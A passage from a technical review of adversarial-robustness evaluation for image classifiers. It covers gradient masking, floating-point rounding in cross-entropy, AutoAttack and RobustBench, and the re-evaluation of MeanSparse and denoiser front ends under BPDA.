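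Räber and colleagues conclude that realism, not gradient masking, makes these compressors hard to attack. Their results rule out masking as severe as Hyperprior's, but not a milder form. The loss was about six times as uneven with CRDR as without it, and at a budget of 16/255 approximate gradients sometimes beat the true ones, which the team interprets as a sign of masking. Masking probably doesn't explain the difference between the high- and low-realism settings, because the loss was no more uneven with high realism than with low. But it may still account for part of the accuracy that both settings retain.

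The team considered EOT unnecessary because the compressors are deterministic. But k-WTA is also deterministic, and averaging over nearby points broke it. Without an attack of that kind, 19.22% is an upper bound, and the true figure may be well below it.

Räber and colleagues also placed the high-realism compressor in front of eleven of the most robust classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and it lowered the accuracy of all eleven.

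## Ballot-mark classifiers: when the attack's settings fail

Ordinary networks can also have disrupted gradients, even without an added component like those in the earlier cases. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained six standard classifiers to tell filled-in ovals from empty ones on scanned ballots. None had a defence, yet PGD could not change the images at all on some of them. These networks were so confident that 32-bit arithmetic was not precise enough to compute the cross-entropy loss accurately.

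### Zero gradients without a defence

The pictures are 40 by 50 pixels in greyscale. The simpler training set has 42,679 clearly filled or clearly empty ovals, and the harder one adds 423,703 artificial marks close to the border between the two classes. The smallest model is a linear classifier with 2,001 parameters. Three others are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. SimpleCNN has three convolutional layers, and ResNet-20 and VGG-16 are deeper. The last two models, CaiT and Twins, are vision transformers with about 57 million parameters each. After training on the simpler set, all six models classified more than 99.9% of new ovals correctly.

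To look for zero gradients, the team ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 on three of the models. The test pictures were 500 filled and 500 empty ovals that the model had classified correctly. For the ResNet-20 trained on the simpler set, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero at the first step on all 1,000 pictures. The same happened for SimpleCNN on all 500 filled ovals but no empty ones, and it never happened for the linear classifier. Training on the harder set reduced the number of pictures with zero gradients to 179 for ResNet-20 but left it almost unchanged, at 498, for SimpleCNN. Starting PGD from a random point may not help, because the gradient can be zero there too.

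### Rounding in the cross-entropy loss

With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient depends on the gap d between the correct logit z(y) and the wrong one z(w). The gradient is

−(1 − p(y)) ∇z(y) + p(w) ∇z(w), where p(w) = 1/(1 + eᵈ).

In exact arithmetic, 1 − p(y) and p(w) are equal, and both are about e⁻ᵈ when the gap d is large. In floating-point arithmetic, 1 − p(y) rounds to zero at a much smaller gap than p(w) does.

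A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. To compute p(y), the software divides 1 by 1 + e⁻ᵈ. Once e⁻ᵈ falls to 2⁻²⁴, that sum rounds to 1, p(y) becomes exactly 1, and the true-class term becomes zero. This happens when the gap d reaches 24 ln 2, or about 17.

The software stores p(w) as a separate number, and 32-bit numbers lie much closer together near 0 than near 1. The smallest positive one is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, and anything below half of that rounds to zero, so the wrong-class term stays nonzero up to a gap of 150 ln 2, or about 104. Numbers below 2⁻¹²⁶, called subnormal, have fewer significant digits. Some hardware and software replace them with zero to save time, which lowers the limit to 126 ln 2, or about 87.

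If the gap is between 17 and 87, the gradient therefore shows the attacker how to raise the wrong logit but not how to lower the correct one. PGD can still use this gradient even though its values are tiny, because PGD uses only their signs.

Mahmood and colleagues worked through two similar-looking marks by hand. The first has logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a gap of 36.6, so p(w) is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient is not zero. The second has logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, and its gradient is zero. The team attributes the zero to underflow, meaning that the result of a division was too small to store. But p(w) is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ here, which 32-bit arithmetic can still store as a subnormal number. Underflow in the division therefore explains the zero only if the software discarded subnormal numbers. Later multiplications on the way back to the input could also have reduced the gradient to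 zero.

The team also suspects TF32, a faster number format that NVIDIA's chips use for convolutions. TF32 makes the logits less accurate, but it covers the same range of sizes as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so it does not lower the underflow limit. In 64-bit arithmetic the two terms would stay nonzero up to gaps of about 37 and 745, so both marks would have kept a gradient, though the team did not test this.

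### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Croce and Hein had proposed a loss that avoids the exponentials, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z(y) − max z(k)) / (z₁ − z₃), with the maximum taken over the wrong classes k.

Here z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest of the other logits. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies the numerator and denominator by ten, and adding a constant to every logit changes neither, so the loss stays the same in both cases. With logits of 8, 5 and 2 and the first class correct, the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. With 80, 50 and 20 it is −30/60, also −0.5, although p(y) rises from 0.95 to a value that 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1.

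The DLR loss needs at least three classes. With two there is no third logit, and using the second in its place would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified picture, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. The targeted version, which aims at a chosen wrong class t, has a similar problem when t ranks third, because dividing z(y) − z(t) by z₁ − z₃ also gives a constant. Croce and Hein therefore replaced z₃ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, so the targeted version needs four classes. AutoAttack uses this targeted version, which can't run on the three-class speech task discussed later.

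For the ballots, Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator, which is the margin loss, z(w) − z(y). Its gradient has no tiny factors that could round to zero. The gradient grows with the logits, but PGD uses only its signs, which don't change when the gradient is multiplied by a positive number.

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss equals log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) and the margin loss equals −d. Each rises whenever the other does, and their gradients point in the same direction. In exact arithmetic, an attack that follows signs would take the same steps with either loss. Large differences between the two in the team's results are therefore most likely due to rounding. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ovals under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD:

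| Network and training set | Loss | ε = 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, simpler | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, simpler | Margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, harder | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, harder | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, harder | Cross-entropy | 100% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
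| SimpleCNN, harder | Margin | 100% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, harder | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, harder | Margin | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

No network can be robust at 255/255, so any accuracy above zero there means the attack has failed. On all four networks in the table, the attack fails this check with the cross-entropy loss and passes it with the margin loss.

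The ResNet-20 trained on the harder set had no robustness even at the smallest budget. The other ResNet-20 had a zero gradient on every picture, but the margin loss found no adversarial examples for it at 4/255 or 8/255 either. A masked gradient makes a measurement unreliable, but the network may still be robust at the budget tested.

VGG-16 gave the most erratic results. APGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy to zero at a budget of 64/255 but only to 45.3% at 255/255. Mahmood and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of computing the gradient. APGD's step size may also have contributed. Its first step is twice the budget, so a larger budget moves the input further, possibly to a point where the gradient is zero.

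On the ResNet-20 trained on the simpler set, FGSM with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 50% at 64/255 and to 0% at 255/255, while PGD and APGD left it at 100%. A one-step attack that beats iterative ones is a known sign of gradient masking. But FGSM should not be able to change an image whose loss gradient is zero, and the paper does not explain how it did.

### How far to rescale

An attacker can also keep the cross-entropy loss and shrink the logits first, as Croce and Hein had done. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated how much to shrink them. The attacker multiplies the logits by a constant c, chosen so that the gap between the top two becomes t. Shrinking the logits makes p(w) larger, which protects it from rounding, but it also multiplies the whole gradient by c. They assume a worst-case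 rounding error of fixed size, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers, so the relative error is smallest when c(1 − p(y)) is largest.

With two classes, c is t/d and 1 − p(y) is 1/(1 + eᵗ), so the attacker should maximise t/(1 + eᵗ). Setting the derivative to zero gives t = 1 + e⁻ᵗ, or t ≈ 1.28, a gap at which the model appears about 78% confident. For the ballot mark with a gap of 97.8, the attacker would divide the logits by about 76. With more classes, the best t depends on all the logits, so the attack recalculates it at every step. After the model has made a mistake, the attack uses a different rule that enlarges the gap as far as underflow allows.

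The method was tested in 100-step attacks on published robust models. On the CIFAR-10 model that was most robust under AutoAttack, cross-entropy left 67.96% accuracy, the margin loss 66.70% and the rescaled cross-entropy 65.95%. AutoAttack, which used at least 4,900 steps, left 65.87%. The improvement was much larger on the CIFAR-10 model whose gradient Croce and Hein had found to be almost entirely zero, where accuracy fell from 79.12% to 40.12%.

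Most of the benefit comes from rescaling itself. An earlier version of the method, which always set the gap to 1, left 65.96% and 40.15% on the same two models. The new version was also slightly worse than the old one on both ImageNet models. On another CIFAR-10 model, the new version left 47.05% where AutoAttack left 39.76%, so it can't replace a varied set of attacks. All these tests used untargeted attacks, although the theory also covers targeted ones.

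It is also unclear how much of the smaller improvements came from avoiding rounding errors. With more than two classes, rescaling changes the relative weight of each wrong class in the gradient, so the attack would take a different path even in exact arithmetic. Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects, but the comparison does not include it.

### How APGD chooses its step size

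Plain PGD uses a fixed step size. Large steps can overshoot a peak of the loss, while small ones may never reach the best region. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and halves the step size when progress slows.

It reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores for a long time before it starts to refine. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these is true:

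1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD continues from the point with the highest loss so far. Each move also combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path. At a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16 brightness levels and falls to an eighth of a level after seven halvings.

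With APGD, the user chooses only the number of steps. Across Croce and Hein's 43 models, replacing the best version of PGD with APGD lowered average accuracy by less than one point with cross-entropy, to 54.00%, and by about two points with the DLR loss, to 48.53%. The choice of loss therefore mattered more than the step-size rule. A better step size also doesn't help when the gradient is too small to give the attack a direction. On the CIFAR-10 model with the nearly zero gradient, APGD left accuracy at 79.67% with cross-entropy and 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss.

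### Checking that the attack is strong enough

A tester has to choose the attack's loss, number of steps, step size, number of restarts and numerical precision. A bad choice of any one can make a network look more robust than it is.

To check the loss, the tester can run the same attack with cross-entropy and with the margin or DLR loss, and count as robust only the pictures that survive both. Croce and Hein found that the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than the DLR loss on a single model but never more than 5 points better. The tester should also report how often the gradient is exactly zero and its typical size. *DRIFT* reported a median L2 size of 1.67, with 90% of values between 0.44 and 5.72. The same check would have immediately revealed the problem with the ballot networks.

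To show that an attack used enough steps, researchers usually plot loss and robust accuracy against the step count. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training, reports that more steps and restarts barely lowered accuracy and concludes that its gradients are not obfuscated. That does not follow, because PGD also produces a flat curve on a picture whose gradient is zero. The paper's AutoAttack results are better evidence.

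Even with a usable gradient, a flat curve may mean only that this attack has stopped improving. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on four robust models with seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. The runs tended to level off, but APGD always reached a higher loss. Longer APGD runs raised the loss more slowly at first but ended higher because they explored for longer. The accuracy at step 100 of a 1,000-step run therefore can't be used as the result of a 100-step run. The tester should plot the final results of separate runs, for example with 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 steps, and keep adding longer runs until neither the loss nor the accuracy changes noticeably.

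Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether such curves also show how robust a network is. He adversarially trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, once with a budget of 0.1 and once with 0.2. Under 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.2, the first version had 8.35% accuracy and the second 68.24%. Their loss curves were nearly the same, ending at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, so he concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish robust networks from weak ones.

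But Durgule recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two versions had similar accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%), so similar curves are to be expected. His measurements of gradient direction are more informative. At the first step, the similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.758 for the first version and 0.198 for the second, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Two networks with similar accuracy at the same budget can therefore differ greatly in how steady their gradients are during PGD, so a steady gradient direction is not a measure of robustness. This evidence comes from one small architecture and wasn't checked with AutoAttack.

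A tester can catch the worst step-size mistakes by checking that the number of steps times the step size is well above 2ε. Otherwise, a pixel that starts at one end of its range may never reach the other. In the ballot test for zero gradients, 20 steps of 0.00155 add up to 0.031, exactly the budget ε. That was enough to count zero gradients but would have been too little to measure robustness. The tester can then try several step sizes, as Croce and Hein did. If the largest steps work best, the gradient is probably unreliable. In their tests, plain PGD beat APGD mainly on models with masked gradients, where steps of 2ε worked best.

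A separate curve should show accuracy against the number of restarts, counted over all runs so far. Many restarts can make up for a simpler attack. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported accuracy of 52.81% under a version of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. AutoAttack later found almost the same accuracy, 52.84%, with far less computation. Aiming each run at a different wrong class is often better than varying the starting point. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, nine targeted APGD runs left lower accuracy than five untargeted ones on 35 of 36 models. On one model, accuracy was 48.41% after the untargeted runs and 35.93% after the targeted ones. Some of this advantage comes from the four extra runs.

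Numerical precision is the easiest setting to overlook. The tester can check the gap between the top two logits for each input and, if many gaps exceed 17, repeat the attack in 64-bit arithmetic or with the logits divided by a constant. Neither change affects the network's decisions, except in rare near-ties, so a large drop in accuracy under attack means that the first test overstated the network's robustness. Overly large logits also cause problems in attacks on other designs. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) attacks a network that assigns each input to a single winning category, using softmax as a smooth approximation of that choice. Sharpening the softmax strengthened the attack, but extreme sharpening made it numerically unstable.

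An attack that doesn't use the model's gradient can serve as a further check. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used SPSA, which estimates the gradient from small random changes to the input. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model but one, and the authors concluded that only that model masked its gradient. The positive result is more convincing than the negative ones, because SPSA used only 16 or 32 random samples per estimate and could easily have been weaker than PGD even on a model with some masking.

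SPSA would not have helped with the ballots if it had used cross-entropy. Once p(y) rounds to 1, the loss, −log p(y), rounds to zero, and small changes to the image don't measurably change it. A gradient-free check therefore needs to use the margin between the logits. Rounding can also invalidate robustness certificates. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) exploited rounding errors to find adversarial examples within the certified radius of linear models and of a neural network.

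## MeanSparse and the RobustBench leaderboard

AutoAttack does not let the tester choose most of the settings that went wrong in the ballot tests. Croce and Hein fixed its losses, number of steps, step-size rule and number of restarts in advance. It became the standard test for image classifiers, and the RobustBench leaderboard uses it to rank models. MeanSparse, a layer that appeared to set new records on the leaderboard, shows how far such a ranking can be trusted when a network contains an unusual component.

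### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in this order, and each one gets only the pictures on which the earlier ones failed:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss makes one run of 100 steps towards any wrong label.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss makes nine runs of 100 steps. Each run aims at one of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original picture.
3. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) makes nine runs of 100 steps, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
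4. Square Attack makes one run of 5,000 queries.

The nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 and nine of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet. An image that is still classified correctly at the end has been through 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries.

FAB poses a different problem from APGD. APGD looks for the most damaging picture within the budget, while FAB looks for the smallest change that produces the target label. The attack succeeds if that change fits the budget. At each step FAB treats the border between the correct class y and the target t as if it were flat. With d = z(y) − z(t), the L∞ distance to a flat border is

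d / (|∂d/∂x₁| + … + |∂d/∂xₙ|).

Like the DLR loss, this fraction does not depend on the scale of the logits, so a model's overconfidence does not stop FAB the way it stops attacks that use cross-entropy.

Square Attack randomly changes square patches of the image. It uses no gradients, so a layer that ruins backpropagation doesn't stop it, but it usually finds fewer adversarial examples than a working gradient attack.

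The table shows how much accuracy each attack left on six of the models that Croce and Hein tested, all under L∞ budgets.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Pang and co-workers, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
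| Chan and co-workers, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Xiao and colleagues (k-WTA), CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one model. The cross-entropy attack lowers the Pang model's accuracy only from 93.52% to 89.48%, although two other attacks reduce it to zero. FAB finds no adversarial examples for the k-WTA network, so accuracy stays at the clean 79.28%. Targeted APGD is the most dependable. Across all 49 deterministic models in the study, it was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, while FAB fell behind by as much as 59 points, Square Attack by 70 and cross-entropy by 89. The four attacks together can also beat the best single attack, because they succeed on different images. On the Wang and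 Zhang model, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 29.10% and the combination reduced it to 26.93%.

### What the fixed settings gain and lose

A designer who wants a defence to look good has little reason to tune an attack well, and one who tries may still tune it badly. An attack with fixed settings avoids both problems and makes results from different papers comparable. AutoAttack was not adapted to any of these defences, yet accuracy under it was lower than the published figure for 48 of the 49 models, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them.

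Croce and Hein also made a version of AutoAttack for randomized networks. It averages 20 gradients at every APGD step, and its Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the network. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that the network's randomness can easily make it classify them correctly again.

Because its settings are fixed, AutoAttack does not adapt to the network's design. Three of its attacks use whatever gradient backpropagation returns, and the fourth stops after 5,000 queries. By comparison, the attack by Tramèr and colleagues that broke k-WTA used about two million evaluations per picture. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

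*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its variety and its "automatic convergence checks". The last of these is overstated. APGD reviews its progress to adjust the step size, but it stops after 100 steps even if the loss is still rising.

### How RobustBench admits and ranks models

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The L∞ budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the L2 budget for the CIFAR datasets is 0.5. Separate leaderboards cover common corruptions such as fog, which involve no attacker. The score on these is the average accuracy over many types and strengths of corruption.

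A model must meet three conditions to enter:

1. Its gradients with respect to the input are in general not zero. Thermometer encoding fails this condition.
2. It makes no random choices, so the same picture always gets the same answer.
3. It runs no optimisation loop when it classifies a picture. Defense-GAN fails here, since it searches for a replacement picture every time.

The organisers exclude defences that break these conditions because they often make gradient attacks harder without being much more robust. Testing them properly takes an attack built for each one, which no standard test can provide, so admitting them would fill the leaderboard with inflated figures. The project's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, exempts methods with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing, from this criticism. Croce and colleagues accept that the conditions bias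 the leaderboard and say they will lift them if reliable standard tests appear.

Designers must also publish a paper and give the organisers the trained weights, though they need not make the weights public. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They accept results without weights only temporarily and mark them as unverified.

Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a reliable result. The k-WTA network is deterministic, has nonzero gradients and contains no optimisation loop, yet AutoAttack overestimated its robustness. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack lowered the network's accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had run. A black-box attack beating white-box ones is a familiar warning sign. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced accuracy under attack from 18.50% to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever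 Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. Other warnings appear when a model seems to break one of the three conditions.

The leaderboard has two columns for robust accuracy. One gives the accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached, including attacks by outsiders. The leaderboard ranks models by the second column.

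### The MeanSparse layer

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that adversarial training weakens the features an attacker can exploit but does not remove them. They look for what remains of these features in small variations around the mean. They argue that a value a network computes very often carries little information about the label, and the values in a layer tend to cluster around their mean. Erasing small deviations from the mean should therefore reduce clean accuracy only slightly while removing some of what an attacker can exploit.

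In a convolutional layer, the outputs of one filter form a channel. For each channel, MeanSparse uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set. An incoming value a becomes

μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and stays a otherwise.

The designers choose one α for the whole network. If μ is 0.40, σ is 1 and α is 0.25, every value from 0.15 to 0.65 becomes 0.40, and values outside that range stay the same. If the values in a channel followed a normal distribution, about a fifth of them would fall in this range.

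The rule comes from a penalty on the number of values that differ from their mean. Let v be a value's distance from the mean, and w the distance that replaces it. The best w minimises

½(w − v)² + c · [w ≠ 0],

where the bracket is 1 if w differs from zero and 0 if it doesn't. Leaving v alone costs c, and replacing it with zero costs ½v². Replacement is cheaper when |v| is below √(2c), so the solution deletes small deviations and leaves large ones untouched. Amini and colleagues did not train with this penalty in the end. They kept only the rule, and tied the threshold to each channel's standard deviation so that they would not have to search for a separate threshold in every layer.

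Inside the band the output is constant, so its derivative is zero. Outside the band the derivative is 1. At each edge the output jumps by ασ.

The zero derivative would hinder training, because most values lie near the mean and no gradient would pass through them during backpropagation. Amini and colleagues considered widening the band gradually during training, but the threshold has no usable gradient either, so they would have had to guess a schedule. Instead, they took already adversarially trained models from the leaderboard, froze the weights, measured the means and standard deviations in one pass over the training set, and inserted the layer before the activation functions. The pass took under two minutes on CIFAR-10.

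The MeanSparse paper tries several values of α and selects the one that gives the highest accuracy under attack while leaving clean accuracy nearly unchanged. On one CIFAR-10 model, α = 0.25 raised accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy from 73.87% to 74.74%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.27% to 93.24%. At α = 0.5, both figures were lower than without the layer. A weakness of this method is that it favors any α that hinders APGD, even if the adversarial examples still exist.

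The MeanSparse layer adds almost no robustness to a network that hasn't been adversarially trained. On one such network, accuracy under APGD at a budget of 8/255 was 0.00% without the layer and at most 0.01% with it.

### The claimed records and the designers' own tests

The first version of the paper claimed that MeanSparse raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%. A later version added the layer to stronger models and claimed records on several leaderboards. The best CIFAR-10 model gained 1.57 points and reached 75.28%. On CIFAR-100 the gain was 2.11 points, to 44.78%, and on ImageNet it was 2.56 points, to 62.12%. With an L2 budget on CIFAR-10, the layer added 2.31 points, to reach 87.28%.

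These comparisons use the same weights with and without the layer, so any difference between the two figures comes from the layer rather than from training. They don't show whether the layer removed adversarial examples or made them harder to find.

Amini and colleagues saw the problem. They write that the layer masks the gradient, and they ran two further tests on a small adversarially trained network, a ResNet-18. One was Square Attack, which needs no gradient. The other was an adaptive version of PGD that knows where the layers are and what they replace. It looks for the change δ that will

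maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ Σ |zⱼ(x + δ) − zⱼ(x)|,

where the sum runs over every value zⱼ that MeanSparse replaces with the mean on the original picture. A second form squares the differences. The extra term steers the attack away from changes that the layer would erase.

| Attack on the ResNet-18 at 8/255 | Without the layer | α = 0.20 | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, both losses | 49.12% | 50.37% | 51.36% |
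| PGD, 50 steps | 51.56% | 53.89% | 55.50% |
| Adaptive PGD, absolute differences | 51.56% | 53.56% | 55.36% |
| Adaptive PGD, squared differences | 51.56% | 53.58% | 55.26% |
| Square Attack | 57.37% | 60.30% | 61.52% |

Accuracy rises from left to right in every row, but Square Attack is too weak for this to establish real robustness, though the designers took it as evidence. Even without the layer, Square Attack leaves accuracy eight points higher than APGD does, so its results don't show whether the layer protects the pictures on which only a gradient attack succeeds. The layer may also hinder Square Attack, because a random change that moves a value within the band has no effect on anything after the layer.

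The adaptive attack is only slightly stronger than the 50-step PGD on which Amini and colleagues based it, and it is weaker than APGD. At α = 0.20 it leaves accuracy of at least 53.56%, while APGD, which isn't adapted to the layer, leaves 50.37%. The adaptive attack's penalty discourages moving masked values out of the band, but an attacker gains most from a masked value by doing this, because the output jumps there. The penalty also doesn't restore the missing gradient, since the attack still backpropagates through the real layers.

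### The same models under BPDA

BPDA suits this layer well because the attacker can treat MeanSparse as the identity function on the backward pass. This approximation is exact outside the band and always close inside it.

Suppose a neuron that supports the correct class takes the value from the example above and multiplies it by −2. At an input of 0.60, the layer outputs 0.40, so the neuron receives −0.80. The true gradient is zero, so APGD does not change the input. If the identity stands in for the layer when computing the gradient, the slope is −2, so the attacker raises the input. The layer's output stays at 0.40 until the input passes 0.65. At 0.66, the layer outputs 0.66 and the neuron receives −1.32.

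As of April 2026, RobustBench listed two MeanSparse models on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard and one on its CIFAR-100 leaderboard, each with a result for APGD with BPDA and both losses. The last column gives the best known accuracy of the original model, before the designers added the layer.

| Base model | With the layer, AutoAttack | With the layer, APGD and BPDA | Without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
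| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

The gain disappears on all three models. On the first, an apparent gain of 1.01 points became a loss of 2.13. On the other two, the losses are 0.61 points (61 images out of 10,000) and 0.41 points. These losses do not prove that the layer does harm, because every figure is an upper bound and a better attack might lower the last column as well. But the figures no longer support the claim that the layer adds robustness. The paper's ImageNet and L2 records rest on the same kind of evidence as its CIFAR records did before BPDA.

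None of the usual checks would have caught this. If the values were normally distributed, about four fifths of them would still pass their gradients on, so the model's gradient is incomplete but not zero, and the model meets the first condition for entry. AutoAttack gives a warning when Square Attack does better than APGD, but on the small network Square Attack did much worse, and the MeanSparse entries apparently carry no such warning on the leaderboard. Accuracy also fell steadily as the budget grew, from 80.97% at 1/255 to 13.41% at 16/255 with α = 0.20.

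MeanSparse nevertheless did far better in its adaptive test than k-WTA, whose robust accuracy fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%. The best MeanSparse model kept 73.10% under BPDA, while an ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard has 0%. Much of the difference is probably due to when the layers were added. The k-WTA layers were present during adversarial training and weakened the attack used to generate the training examples. Amini and colleagues added MeanSparse after training, so the weights had already learned from examples generated with a working gradient. Almost all the credit for the 73.10% belongs to the people who trained the base model, using 300 million additional synthetic images.

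### What a rank can support

The leaderboard ranks models by upper bounds on their robust accuracy. For networks made of familiar parts, these bounds seem to be fairly tight. The April 2026 list for CIFAR-10 has 99 entries, and another attack has beaten AutoAttack on 16 of them. In 12 of those 16, the difference is less than 0.4 points. Croce and colleagues report that in 2020 the two best attacks on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues differed by 0.03 points.

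The other four entries have gaps of more than two points, and all four contain an unusual layer. Two are the MeanSparse models, one is k-WTA, and the fourth contains a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. Its designers built this model from one with a best known accuracy of 66.56%. The new model had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but APGD examples transferred from the original model reduced that to 64.20%. Here, too, a new component seemed to add several points to an adversarially trained network but added none.

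This pattern may partly reflect which models people chose to attack. An unusual design that enters near the top attracts attackers, but people may not have tried hard to break some of the 83 entries with identical figures in both columns. Still, AutoAttack's result alone is weak support for a claim about a new layer, especially when the claimed gain is only one or two points. A designer can make the claim much stronger by attacking the same weights with and without the layer, using BPDA or another suitable attack on the version that has it.

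Comparisons between different teams' entries are even weaker evidence about a layer. The first and fourth models on the CIFAR-10 list differ by 2.64 points, but they also have different architectures, and one team used 300 million synthetic images while the other used 50 million. A model's rank reflects its whole design and training, tested against perturbations of one maximum size under one norm. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result does not guarantee safety in real use.

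The leaderboard also doesn't show how much clean accuracy the top models lost through robust training. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind but criticizes it for having no undefended models for comparison. That is slightly too strong, since the CIFAR-10 list ends with one ordinarily trained network, a WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy. But the larger architectures at the top have no such counterpart.

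## Three image defences that AutoAttack overrated

AutoAttack overestimated the accuracy of the MeanSparse models by two or three percentage points, but its error was much larger on three other CIFAR-10 designs. Adaptive attacks with the same perturbation budget of 8/255 lowered their accuracy to 73, 51 and 29 points below AutoAttack's figures. The first two designs masked their gradients. The third had usable gradients, but AutoAttack used them to optimize the wrong objective.

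### A smooth front end that masks gradients

Thermometer encoding, k-WTA and MeanSparse all have discontinuous outputs, which explains why their gradients mislead an attacker. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) produced the same effect with a network that has no such layer. Their aim was to document how badly AutoAttack can fail, not to propose a defence.

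The defence puts a small denoiser called DnCNN, a network that removes noise from photographs, in front of an ordinary classifier. DnCNN consists of standard convolutional layers and a skip connection, which adds the input picture to their output. For a picture x, the front end therefore computes x + r(x), where r(x) is the correction from the convolutional layers. Engineers often add skip connections because they help gradients to flow, so nothing in this design suggests that it would stop an attack.

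Boytsov and colleagues used an unusual training method. They froze the weights of a trained classifier and adversarially trained only the front end, using a tiny learning rate of about 10⁻⁶ and at most one pass through the training images. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 normally takes dozens of passes. The resulting front end leaves the image almost unchanged, so the classifier keeps its clean accuracy.

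The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for ResNet-18 classifiers that had only ordinary training before the team added the front end. The last two columns are for a randomised ensemble, which uses one of its three models at random each time it runs.

| Attack | One model | One model with front end | Ensemble | Ensemble with front ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 0% | 88% | 2% | 89% |
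| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | – | 75% | – | 70% (with Square Attack) |
| Square Attack alone | 1% | 1% | 76% | 74% |
| PGD with BPDA | – | 0% | – | 3% |

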